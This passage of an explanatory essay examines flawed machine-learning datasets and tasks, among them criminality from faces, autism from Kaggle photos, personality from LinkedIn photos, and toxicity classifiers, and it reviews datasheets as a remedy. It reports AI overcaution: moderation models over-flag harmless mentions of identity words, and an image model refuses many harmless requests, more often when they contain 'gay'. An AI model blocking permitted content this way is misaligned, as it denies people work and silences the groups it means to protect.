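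In their response, Wu and Zhang called it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as ground truth. They conceded that they had not been able to control for social class, and guessed that their accuracy would fall if they did. They denied any racist intent, opposed any practical use, and said they had only wanted to know whether software could form first impressions as people do. That aim is hard to reconcile with the original paper, because its labels came from the police rather than from anyone's impressions, and its abstract describes the method as free of human bias.

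They also accused journalists of ignoring base rates. Using a crime rate of 0.36% for China, they calculated that a man whom their software flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. The arithmetic is correct, and the low result is a good argument against using the software. But a crime rate is different from the share of men who are criminals, and the calculation assumes that the model would make as few mistakes on the general public as it did on their photos, which critics doubted.

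In this case, the trait is incoherent, the labels don't measure it, and a shortcut made the prediction look successful. Using photos from a single source would remove the shortcut, but arrests and convictions would still not measure character.

### Intelligence from short written answers

Paullada and colleagues criticise GermEval 2020 Task 1, a competition that used writing instead of faces. People taking a German college's aptitude test had looked at ambiguous drawings and written brief answers about what the figures were doing and feeling. The organisers ranked these people by their combined school grades and IQ-test scores, then asked teams to reproduce the ranking from the answers alone. The best team's ranking had a correlation of less than 0.4 with the real one, so the answers accounted for less than a sixth of the variation in rank.

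A weak correlation isn't surprising, because people with good grades may write longer answers and make fewer spelling mistakes, and so may people who grew up speaking German at home. The score doesn't show whether the software detected good grades or a German-speaking upbringing. The ranking makes the result even harder to interpret, because someone with excellent grades and an average IQ score could have the same rank as someone with average grades and an excellent IQ score.

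The organisers defended the project in a paper whose title includes the phrase "forbidden research or gain of knowledge". Studying how people's writing relates to their test results could be legitimate, but a competition to rank individuals is harder to justify. The organisers already had everyone's scores, so the software could only be useful for people who had not taken the tests, and for them it would be a poor substitute. The main defect is that the inputs contain too little information about the trait. Better software might extract somewhat more, but a few sentences about a drawing were never likely to be enough to estimate anybody's IQ reliably.

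### Autism from children's faces

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, uploaded more than 2,900 photos of children's faces to Kaggle, a site owned by Google where people share datasets. Half were labelled "autistic" and half "not autistic". According to *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, a news report in The Transmitter, Piosenka took photos from websites about autism. The dataset doesn't identify the children, so nobody can check whether any of them had a diagnosis. It is also doubtful that they or their parents agreed to take part in research.

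Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026) quotes Tim Kersjes, Springer Nature's head of research integrity, saying that the comparison photos came from across the internet. If so, this dataset has much the same flaw as Wu and Zhang's, because a model could learn what kind of website a photo came from. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, told The Transmitter that the varied lighting, angles and expressions would make any real facial difference harder to detect. High scores on these photos are therefore suspicious. *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.2% accuracy on 2,936 images from Kaggle, apparently a version of the same collection.

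Mohammadi, Rezaei‐Hachesu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, took two models trained on the Kaggle photos and tested them on 19 children in Iran, nine of them autistic. One model classified 8 children correctly and the other 13. Tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about 8% of the time, so neither result is good evidence that the models had learned anything about autism.

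The team then trained both models further on photos of 55 other local children, after which the models got 13 and 17 right. The second result is very unlikely to be luck, but the background or lighting could have revealed which group a child was in, because the team filmed autistic children in a clinic and the others in a kindergarten. The children's sex could also have helped the model, since boys made up 81% of the autistic group and 55% of the other group. Calling every boy autistic and every girl not autistic would have correctly classified 62% of the 92 children in the local collection. Mohammadi and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and say that they do not establish clinical validity.

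Even with perfect labels, a test set in which half of the children are autistic would give parents a misleading idea of what a positive result means. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of autistic children, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of the others. If p is the share of children who are autistic, the share of flagged children who really are autistic is

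0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

For 1,000 children, this gives:

| Autistic children | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (half, as in the dataset) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 30 (3%) | 27 | 97 | 22% |

The World Health Organization estimates that about one child in 100 is autistic, a figure Kaur and colleagues cite. At that rate, only 8% of flags would be right, the same as for the lie detector used on job applicants. The classifier's accuracy is 90% in every case, so readers can't see the difference if a paper reports only accuracy. A test with many false alarms can still be worthwhile if a positive result leads only to a proper assessment. More of its flags would also be right among children whom a doctor already suspects of being autistic, because more of those children are. But it would be wrong to tell the parents of a flagged child that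 the result is 90% certain.

Gail Alvares, an autism researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, considers the link between facial features and autism a valid line of research. A fetus's face and brain develop at around the same time, so differences in one might reflect differences in the other. Testing this would require many photos, taken with consent and under controlled conditions, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis. Alvares and Bishop both say that facial features can't be used to diagnose autism. Researchers might find an average difference between the two groups that is much too small to diagnose any one child.

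The problem with the Kaggle dataset is therefore its labels, and fixing it requires collecting new data. Unlike "criminal", "autistic" has a reasonably clear clinical meaning that researchers could apply. Whether faces carry enough information about autism to be useful remains an open question, and the dataset's thousands of unverified photos provide almost no evidence either way.

The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite a version of the dataset. In November 2025 Springer Nature began retracting 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters that used it, and by March 2026 it had nearly finished. By then the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, and Elsevier, PLOS and Wiley had retracted others. Medical Brief reports that dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no notice.

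Frontiers retracted two papers in May 2026. One team disputed the *Retraction* (2026) of its paper on classifying faces, while the other accepted the *Retraction* (2026) of its paper on robot-assisted therapy. In August, Wiley and the Institution of Engineering and Technology published a *Retraction* (2026) of a comparison of image models. Kaggle had removed the original dataset by May 2022, but copies remained available. *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a scathing blog post about papers based on dubious datasets, describes a copy with 3,374 images. The Elsevier journal *Heliyon* has issued an expression of concern about a paper that used this copy.

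Piosenka replied to a critic on Kaggle that the photos were already public and that nothing could be more ethical than helping to detect autism early. Researchers who had used the dataset in a paper on recognising autistic children's emotions gave a different defence. According to the paper's *Retraction* (2025) in *PLOS One*, they said they had acted in good faith and followed what they took to be standard practice in computer science. They disagreed with the retraction, as did four of the six authors in another *Retraction* (2025) that the journal published the same day.

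The good-faith defence is believable, and it clearly illustrates problem legitimisation. A well-known website hosted the dataset and other researchers had published papers on it, so new users apparently saw no need to ask how anyone knew which children were autistic. The retractions have not entirely stopped researchers from using the dataset. Kaur and colleagues' paper appeared in a Frontiers journal in June 2026, a month after Frontiers had retracted the two others. They warn that the dataset lacks information about age, gender, ethnicity and how the photos were taken, but still recommend their method for early screening. The same journal had already retracted an earlier paper on diagnosing autism from faces, after an expert found that the study's design could not justify its conclusions.

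### Personality from LinkedIn photos

The most careful of the five projects is an economics paper, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026). It used software to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of 96,000 business-school graduates from photos of their faces. The team found that these scores predict the rank of a graduate's business school, pay, job changes and promotion.

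Guenzel and colleagues explain where the scores come from in a 2024 draft. In 2020, Kachur and colleagues trained neural networks on photos of people who had filled in a personality questionnaire. For people outside the training set, the scores from photos correlated with the questionnaires at 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait and whether the person was a man or a woman. The photo scores therefore account for between 2% and 13% of the variation in how people describe themselves. Guenzel and colleagues note that ratings by colleagues and other peers aren't hugely better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.41.

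These are low figures for a measure of personality. A photo score that correlates at 0.36 with a questionnaire is guaranteed to correlate positively with real personality only if the questionnaire correlates with real personality at more than 0.93. That doesn't make a negative correlation likely, but it means the photo scores need independent support, which Guenzel and colleagues look for in people's careers.

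To measure the link with pay, they used a statistical model to find which photo scores went with higher pay in a graduate's first job, and called that combination "desirable". They then compared the fifth of graduates with the most desirable scores with the fifth who had the least desirable ones. The draft reports these differences in pay:

| What the comparison takes into account | Men | Women |
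|---|---|---|
| Photo scores alone | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also race, attractiveness, age, features of the photo and business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Also type of job | 2.8% | 4.2% |

After the first set of controls, the difference for men was slightly larger than the pay gap between Black and white men in the sample (3.5%), and the difference for women was smaller than the gap between Black and white women (7.3%). The photo-score differences are inflated because the team defined "desirable" by what predicted pay in the same data, so the top group was bound to come out ahead. The inflation is probably slight, since the data covered tens of thousands of people and only five traits.

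A bigger problem is that nobody observed what the graduates earned. Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, estimates pay from factors such as employer, position, industry, location and seniority. Two people who match on all the factors it uses will have the same estimated pay, whatever their actual salaries. The result is therefore about which kinds of job people get, and it can't show that people with certain faces earn more than colleagues who do the same work.

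The career results show that the photos contain information related to people's careers, but they are weaker evidence that this information is about personality. Recruiters and admissions officers also see applicants' faces, and if they favour a certain look, people who have it will get better jobs regardless of their personality. Wealthier graduates may also pay for better portraits. Guenzel and colleagues adjust for attractiveness, smiling, glasses, blur and signs of editing, which should remove some of these effects, but the adjustments can't cover everything a recruiter might respond to.

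Two other findings give some support to the personality interpretation. First, photos from business-school directories, taken eight years earlier on average, gave similar scores to the LinkedIn photos, which makes it less likely that success had changed how people presented themselves. This shows that the scores are reliable, but not that they are valid, since software that responded only to chin shape would be just as consistent. Second, the scores behave rather like questionnaire scores. Conscientiousness was associated with attending a higher-ranked school and extraversion with a lower-ranked one, and earlier questionnaire research had found the same directions for test and course results. A simple bias towards good-looking people would not obviously produce that pattern. The match is imperfect, however, because agreeableness had opposite effects for men and women, and the earlier studies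 also disagreed about it.

The draft suggests three ways a face might be connected with personality. Genes could influence both, and so could hormones before or after birth. People could also treat someone differently because of their face, which could change how that person behaves. The team leaves other researchers to find out which of these matter. A more direct test would be to give a sample of the graduates the questionnaire and check whether the photo scores still predict their careers after accounting for their answers. If they did, the scores would probably reflect something besides the personality traits they are supposed to measure.

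Predicting personality is the least flawed of the five tasks. The Big Five are well-established traits and the questionnaires are a respectable source of labels, but photos contain only a little information about what the questionnaires measure. That may be enough for research on large groups, where individual errors partly cancel out, but it is a poor basis for decisions about individuals. According to the draft itself, the vast majority of the variation in careers remains unexplained.

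Guenzel and colleagues themselves warn that the growing use of such software to screen job applicants threatens individual autonomy and could lead to statistical discrimination, in which an employer judges someone by the average for people like them. For example, an employer might reject a reliable applicant because people with similar faces tend to leave their jobs sooner. In the summary of their 2024 draft, they gave the same warning but also called the method suitable for wide adoption in hiring. They left that recommendation out of the 2026 summary. The draft also listed as an advantage that photo scores may be harder to manipulate than questionnaires, but an applicant whom the software had misjudged would find the scores equally hard to correct.

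## How the three harms cause, hide and worsen one another

Wu and Zhang's project on "criminal" faces combined an ill-founded task with a spurious correlation, and its results also portrayed men with certain features as dangerous. The three harms often occur together because one causes another. One can also hide another, and fixing one can make another worse.

### From insults to a spurious cue

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how the software many websites use to find abusive comments can end up penalising the people whom abusers target. The team, from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, trained models on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

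The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the team's test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The dataset contained a lot of abuse that used the word "gay" and not much ordinary conversation that did, so about 58% of comments containing it were toxic, six times the usual rate. This made the word a useful cue for toxicity, even though every label could have been correct.

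When data makes a model biased, who gets hurt depends on how a website uses the model's scores. A website that deletes every comment above a certain score will silence gay people for mentioning who they are. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead check the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones straight away, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. If the moderators publish everything in one batch, the bias may make no difference to the writers.

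A shortage of examples can also create a misleading cue. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, imagine a hate-speech detector for Portuguese. The word *bicha* means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. A random sample of Portuguese from the web would come mostly from Brazil, so a model trained on it might wrongly flag people in Portugal who use the word to mean a queue.

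To repair the Wikipedia data, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the models on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]". For each identity term t, they compared its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that the model flagged, with the overall rate, and added up the differences:

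Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

This total fell by 29% when the team added the chosen passages and rose by 5% when they added the same number of random passages instead. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The skew in the data was therefore a cause of the bias, although most of the variation between terms remained.

### Moderation tools since then

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they still relied heavily on identity words. Replacing a word for the dominant group with "gay" in an otherwise unchanged sentence raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. However, words for Latino people often received lower scores than words for white people.

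The same pattern makes the services miss abuse that doesn't name its target. On ToxiGen, whose hateful sentences mostly avoid obvious slurs, OpenAI's service missed 33% of them and Perspective API missed 75%. Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences, so part of the difference comes from where each service sets its threshold.

Hartmann and colleagues could not see the companies' training data, so they could only infer the cause of this behaviour. But HateXplain, a public dataset they used, has the same skew as the Wikipedia comments. In it, 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral word for a marginalised group had the label "hate speech".

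Some platforms are now replacing these services with language models that are given a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. Agreement between the models and the community, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where zero means no better than chance. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black people have reclaimed.

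One of the models, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but it was designed to check conversations with chatbots, so the test was a slightly unfair measure of it. The annotators were also told to assume that each post's author belonged to the group, which probably made more posts seem friendly to them than to a reader without that instruction.

Explaining reclaimed language to the models helped some of them, but not always by improving their judgement. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed slurs were acceptable, it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and hateful uses, though its scores for hateful posts fell about half as much.

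These newer failures are harder to attribute to a particular dataset. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that language models' false alarms occur alongside associations between toxicity and whole topics, especially politics. It suggests two possible causes: a skewed mix of topics in the original training data, and later safety training that penalises some themes too heavily. If safety training is the cause, developers' attempts to prevent harmful portrayals are creating spurious cues.

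### How a shortcut protects a bad task

When a shortcut makes an ill-founded task look feasible, researchers may treat the shortcut as a fact about a group. Wang and Kosinski took their software's success as support for a biological theory, but the software may have relied on grooming and other choices in dating photos. Paullada and colleagues cite Andrew Gelman and co-authors, who object that the study implies an "essential homosexual nature".

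An ill-founded task also makes shortcuts harder to recognise. If a model identifies cows by the grass around them, the mistake is obvious because people know it should be looking at the animal. But no facial feature is known to show criminality, so there is no correct cue to compare the model's cues with. If critics point out that the model relies on smiles or camera angles, researchers can control for those and try again. Each round of corrections may give the impression that the task is sound and only the data need work.

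Reports of a shortcut need careful wording, because saying that "the model used the background" suggests that better photos would solve the problem. They would for a model meant to recognise cows, but not for one meant to detect criminality.

### Categories that call for a stereotype

A task's definition can determine how a dataset portrays people before anyone collects an example. Paullada and colleagues describe a review of pornography-detection software, which found that developers mostly framed the task as detecting thin, naked, female-looking bodies with little body hair. Detecting pornography is a reasonable task, but this definition treats only one kind of body as sexual. Similarly, Leuner's dataset about sexual orientation contained no bisexual people.

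In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) show what image models do when asked to depict a category that has no reliable appearance. They gave 1,002 computer-generated faces to two models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, and asked them to make each person look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and gay or straight. They told the models not to add flags, symbols or other people, because in a pilot the models had used rainbow pins and romantic partners to convey sexual orientation.

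Google's model almost never refused to draw a face to match a sexual orientation. OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30% of these requests, depending on the set of faces, even after five tries. Yet both models consistently refused when the team showed them a photo and asked whether the person was gay or straight.

To test whether the "gay" and "straight" pictures differed, the team trained classifiers to tell them apart. The classifiers were right 83 to 88% of the time, compared with 50 to 53% for two batches made with the same instruction, which is about the same as guessing. Hair mattered much more for telling apart the pictures of women than those of men. This fits an old stereotype about lesbians and short hair, although the measurement doesn't show which hairstyles the models drew.

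The people in these generated pictures don't exist, so they have no sexual orientation. A classifier can still reach 88% because the image models generated different-looking pictures for the two groups. If the pictures were published as a dataset for detecting sexual orientation, it would have perfectly consistent labels and support a respectable score, but contain no information about gay people. A stereotype in the pictures could therefore give the classifier a shortcut, and the resulting score could make the task seem legitimate.

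The differences also carried over into text. The team gave the altered pictures to the language models without saying how they had been altered, and asked for short character sketches. Jobs in fashion and theatre were more common in sketches of the "gay" pictures, and football in sketches of the "straight" ones. Sketches of "straight" women mentioned nursing more often.

When Datta and colleagues asked models for people with and without a criminal record, the models produced them more than 97% of the time. Classifiers distinguished the two groups with an average accuracy of 71 to 87%, though accuracy varied a lot between runs.

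The study covers two commercial models. It doesn't trace the stereotypes to particular training data or measure whether the pictures changed anybody's beliefs. Refusing the requests is an imperfect remedy. OpenAI's model refused more often when a request contained "gay" than when it contained "straight", so its safeguard seems to treat the word itself as a warning sign, as the early toxicity models did.

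### More faces for a contested task

When a dataset has too few people from one group, the usual remedy is to add more of them. This helps with software that detects pedestrians, because a person the car fails to detect may die. The benefit is less clear for software that sorts faces into male and female. More photos of darker-skinned women should reduce its mistakes about them, but it will still assign everyone one of two genders by appearance. A company can then advertise equal accuracy for every skin colour as proof of fairness, which makes the task itself look more legitimate.

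Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, questions whether inclusion is a general remedy for biased data. Calls for inclusion appear to address the danger that technology will misrepresent people, but they do not solve the problem of widespread data collection and surveillance. Hoffmann analyses inclusion in terms of "discursive violence", roughly the harm people do through the language and categories they apply to others. On this view, a group can be included in a dataset without having any say over its categories or how it is used.

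Bergman and colleagues add practical reasons for the objection. They note that some traits, including gender identity and sexual orientation, may be impossible to observe meaningfully. Being in a dataset usually also means being watched, so some communities may prefer to stay out. Adding more examples of a group doesn't help its members if the system works against their interests, and they warn that debates about representation should not distract from the question of whether to deploy the technology at all.

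There is still a case for varied test data, because a developer can't see that a system fails for a group the test leaves out. Buolamwini and Gebru exposed the failures of commercial gender classifiers by testing them on photos of members of parliament from several countries. It therefore helps to distinguish adding people to a test from adding them to a product's training data, since a test with more Black women can provide evidence against a gender classifier as well as a way to improve it.

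### Deleting a cue can move the errors

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting identity words to stop a model from relying on them can help some people and hurt others, even when the model could get the same information elsewhere.

Their explanation starts with a model that has more features than training examples. Suppose the right answer is y = 2a + 2b + 2c, and a spurious cue is s = a + 2b − 2c. The only training example has a = 1 and b = c = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. The model cannot learn from this example how b and c affect y.

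Many formulas fit this example, and training of this kind picks the one with the smallest weights (strictly, the smallest sum of squared weights). Without the cue, that formula is 2a. With the cue, it is a + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2. The two formulas make different mistakes on new cases:

| New case | Right answer | With the cue | Without the cue |
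|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Deleting the cue hurts people like those in the top row and helps people like those in the bottom row. Khani and Liang prove that knowing how often the cue and the label occur together is not enough to predict which groups will be hurt. Deleting the cue may therefore still do harm even when the cue and the label are balanced.

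A similar pattern appeared in Wikipedia comments containing any of 17 identity words. Replacing those words with a placeholder lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 89.0%. But accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 percentage points, while accuracy on toxic comments containing it fell by 40. So gay people would have fewer of their comments wrongly flagged but would see more abuse.

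Those figures come from a simple model trained on only 500 labelled comments, so current systems may behave differently. Some labels were doubtful, including one that marked as toxic a statement that a user "is gay". In a separate experiment with pictures of digits, the difference between models with and without the cue shrank as the training data grew.

Deleting one cue can also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang trained models to predict whether celebrities in photos were wearing lipstick, with earrings as a spurious cue. When they withheld hair colour, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. They then used a model with the earrings cue to label 50,000 extra photos, and trained a second model on those labels without the cue. This recovered most of the average accuracy lost by deleting the earrings cue, but the method helped less with the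 toxic comments.

Adding harmless examples to a toxicity classifier's training data seems a better first step than deleting words. When Dixon and colleagues added such examples, false positive rates became more even across identity terms, and false negative rates became no less even. They tested the model on artificial sentences, so a website would still need to check how much real abuse the repaired model misses.

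### Audits that guess race and emotion

Like Girrbach and colleagues, Datta and colleagues used a contested method to show that a harm exists. They trained classifiers to separate "gay" faces from "straight" ones, which is close to the task they criticise. They limited the risk by using invented faces and giving other researchers only controlled access to the pictures.

*Unmasking LAION-5B* does something similar with photos of real people. It started with about a million image links from LAION-5B, retrieved 464,161 of the images and found 79,902 usable faces. Two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated each person's age, gender and race, and a third labelled their facial expression.

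FairFace classified 57 to 61% of the faces in the two parts of the dataset as male, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. Both programs classified the same faces, so the gap of at least nine percentage points comes from the programs rather than the sample. Random sampling adds only about half a point of uncertainty, so collecting more faces would do almost nothing to settle the true figure. The results also differed for Black women, who were under-represented according to DeepFace and slightly over-represented according to FairFace.

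The findings about emotion are weaker still. The expression model was right 66.4% of the time on a standard test. In LAION-5B it linked men with anger and women with happiness, which the paper describes as a stereotype in the data, but some of that stereotype could have come from the model's errors. Suppose 5% of men and 5% of women in a set of photos look angry, and a model labels all of them correctly. If it also wrongly labels 10% of the other men and 2% of the other women as angry, it will label 14.5% of all the men and 6.9% of all the women as angry.

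The link between men and anger stayed almost constant when recalculated on 1,000 random resamples of the same labels. This rules out a fluke of sampling but can't reveal a consistent error by the expression model used in the audit. If that model relied on a spurious correlation, the result would look the same as a harmful portrayal in the dataset.

The authors can reasonably defend using demographic programs, because LAION-5B has billions of images and no information about who is in them, so people could not label it all by hand. Both programs found more men than women and a White majority, and their agreement is useful even if the exact shares are uncertain. Without some estimate, developers would know even less about the faces their models learn from. The authors also acknowledge that the two programs may share biases, that the fixed categories ignore much of human diversity, and that an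 even balance isn't always the fairest one. They recommend checking the results against people's descriptions of themselves or human labels.

Auditors can also claim that their use of the software is less harmful than others, because they count groups and make no decision about anyone. But the authors supply a file with the link to each of the 79,902 images and the guessed age, gender, race and emotion of each face, which somebody could use to train another classifier. Publishing only the totals, or releasing individual labels on request as Girrbach and colleagues did, would protect the people in the photos better, but would make the work somewhat harder for other researchers to check.

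The broad finding that LAION-5B contains more men than women seems reliable. But human labellers need to check the link between men and anger without seeing whether each face belongs to a man or a woman, which may be difficult to arrange.

### Each harm without the others

The three harms do not always occur together. Datasets for detecting pedestrians can contain too few darker-skinned people even though the task is worthwhile and every label is correct. The shortage need not create a spurious correlation, because each darker-skinned person who appears still has the label "pedestrian".

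Khani and Liang made a dataset that has a spurious correlation but no representational harm or problem legitimisation, since it shows no people and reading digits is a reasonable task. Each picture shows two handwritten digits, and the model must name the one on the left. The digit on the right matches it 90% of the time. A model trained on 1,000 of these pictures scored 96.6% when the digits matched and 53.4% when they didn't. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a stronger case, in which models relied almost entirely on background brightness in a dataset called Squares.

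The German competition to rank students by IQ scores and grades comes close to problem legitimisation without the other two harms, although spelling and upbringing may have served as cues. A benchmark for predicting next week's lottery numbers from last week's would be a clearer example. It would portray no group, its labels would be accurate, and no model would beat chance for long, but a public leaderboard could still persuade newcomers that the problem was worth working on.

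Because the harms can occur separately, passing a check for one is little evidence that a dataset is free of the others. A model can still learn a shortcut from a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, and the task may be pointless even if the dataset contains no shortcuts.

### Diagnosing a hiring-video dataset

Suppose a recruitment company publishes 4,000 one-minute videos of job applicants describing a time they led a team. Recruiters watched the videos and labelled 1,000 of the applicants "high potential". A model predicts 85% of the labels correctly, whereas labelling nobody "high potential" would be correct 75% of the time. The company announces that software can spot future leaders.

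An auditor should start with the task. The labels record recruiters' impressions of applicants after a minute of video, and nobody checked which applicants went on to lead a team well. The company could follow the people it hired, but it would learn nothing about how those it rejected would have led. The dataset might support a study of recruiters' first impressions, but it can't support a benchmark for leadership. A more accurate model would only reproduce those impressions more faithfully.

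Suppose 600 applicants in the dataset said on their application forms that they speak with a foreign accent. Only 30 of them (5%) have the label "high potential", compared with 970 of the other 3,400 (29%). The dataset therefore portrays leaders as people who rarely have foreign accents, and any person or model that learns from it will pick up this portrayal.

The auditor can then look for shortcuts. The company filmed some applicants in its office because its staff had recommended them, and the recruiters knew this. The others filmed themselves at home:

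| | Filmed in the office | Filmed at home |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Labelled "high potential" | 700 | 300 |

A rule that labels everyone filmed in the office as high potential, and everyone filmed at home as not high potential, gets 700 + 2,700 labels right, or 85%. The model's whole score could therefore come from recognising the office. To test this, the auditor could train a second model on the videos with the applicants blacked out and the sound removed, and check whether the original model is more than 70% accurate on the office videos and more than 90% accurate on the home videos.

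The office also explains part of the difference between accents. Suppose only 30 of the 600 applicants with foreign accents came to the office. If only the place of filming mattered, about 78 of the 600 would have the label (30 × 0.7 + 570 × 0.1), or 13%. The real figure is 5%, so the recruiters may also have reacted to the accents, or the answers may have differed. Asking other recruiters to rate written transcripts would help to separate these explanations.

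The obvious repairs for one harm could worsen another. If the company blurs the background, a model may rely more on accents, which also predict the label. If it recruits more applicants with foreign accents, it will collect more of the same doubtful judgements. The better-balanced dataset may also make the leadership test look fairer than it is.

The auditor asks about the task first because the answers to the other questions depend on it. The auditor can't call the office a spurious cue without knowing what the model is supposed to detect, and has no good reason to collect more people's faces and accents for a test that shouldn't exist. Asking about the task also takes little effort, since it requires reading the labelling instructions rather than training a model. The auditor checks portrayal before shortcuts because removing a cue can shift errors from one group to another, and noticing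 that shift requires knowing how each group fared before. After any repair, the auditor should check the groups again.

This order is for deciding what to repair, but some problems shouldn't wait. If a video is online without the applicant's consent, the company should take it down immediately. If the company is convinced that its task is sound, an auditor may also do better to start with the blacked-out videos, because managers might argue for months about what leadership means but would struggle to explain how an empty office shows it.

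## Documentation, withdrawal and regulation of datasets

An auditor who finds all three harms in a dataset of hiring videos can't make the company fix them. But the company can document how it made the dataset, a website can stop hosting it, a journal can reject papers that use it, and a government can restrict products built with it. Documentation helps most against representational harms and spurious correlations. Of the measures tried so far, only laws have ruled out whole tasks, and they have ruled out only a few.

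### What a datasheet records

Manufacturers supply electronic components with a datasheet that lists their characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset should have one too. They wrote questions for dataset creators to answer under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while it is still possible to change plans.

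Some questions are about how a dataset portrays people, such as which groups it identifies, how large each group is and whether any content might be offensive. Others can expose shortcuts, because makers have to say how they obtained the data and whether anyone checked it. Critics could spot the likely shortcut in Wu and Zhang's photos because the paper disclosed where each group's photos came from. The autism photos had no such record, so they were much harder to check.

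A datasheet is weaker protection against an ill-founded task. One of its questions is whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for, but creators who believe that a voice reveals honesty won't list honesty detection. Gebru and colleagues make clear that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity, though it may contain enough information to show that validity is lacking. For example, a reader who learns that the honesty labels came from strangers listening to short clips has good reason to doubt them.

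Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a similar document for language datasets, called a data statement. It describes the variety of language and the people who produced and labelled the data. A developer in Portugal who reads that a Portuguese dataset is mostly Brazilian, for example, has some warning that its labels may treat *bicha* as a slur.

### How fully makers complete the documents

Dataset creators tend to document technical details much better than risks. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that about 92% of the documentation it examined described the examples and 95% described earlier uses. Only two datasets, both on the hosting site Hugging Face, listed uses to avoid, although such a list is probably the most useful entry for preventing problem legitimisation. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports a similar pattern in data cards, a shorter kind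 of datasheet, which were weak on privacy, legal and ethical questions, and limitations.

Research papers do better on some of these points. *CroissantMiner* (2026) checked 602 papers about datasets against a list of 30 items, and the average paper covered 64% of them. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations and possible uses, but fewer than 25% gave the collection period or explained what data were missing. Without collection dates, it is hard to tell whether a model could have been trained on the data before being tested on it. Completeness can overstate the quality of documentation, since a vague sentence about limitations may count as much as a frank one.

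Hosting sites have a lot of influence over how datasets are documented. The 2025 study found that dataset makers often supplied information when a site's form had a field for it, and almost never did otherwise. Adding a field for "uses to avoid" would therefore be an easy improvement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and argues that no training dataset should enter a registry without a datasheet.

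*AdaQE-CG* and *CroissantMiner* present software that produces parts of this documentation automatically. Such tools could help people who want to use an old, poorly documented dataset. But Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets, because they want dataset creators to reflect on their choices as they write.

### Data genealogy

A datasheet depends on what the makers know and are willing to disclose. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, propose "data genealogy", a historical investigation that outsiders can carry out. They compare benchmark datasets to infrastructure, which people stop noticing once it works. Researchers who use an established dataset every day can easily forget that somebody chose its categories and sources. The proposed research has four questions, each with its own methods:

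- How do makers describe and justify their decisions? Researchers would closely read papers and documentation.
- In what circumstances did people create the major benchmarks? Researchers would interview the makers and others who worked on them.
- How does a benchmark become authoritative? Researchers would study citations and links between institutions.
- How do people collect and label data now? Researchers would observe them at work in computer science labs.

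The third question is the most relevant to problem legitimisation. No one can answer it in a datasheet written at release, because a dataset gains most of its authority afterwards.

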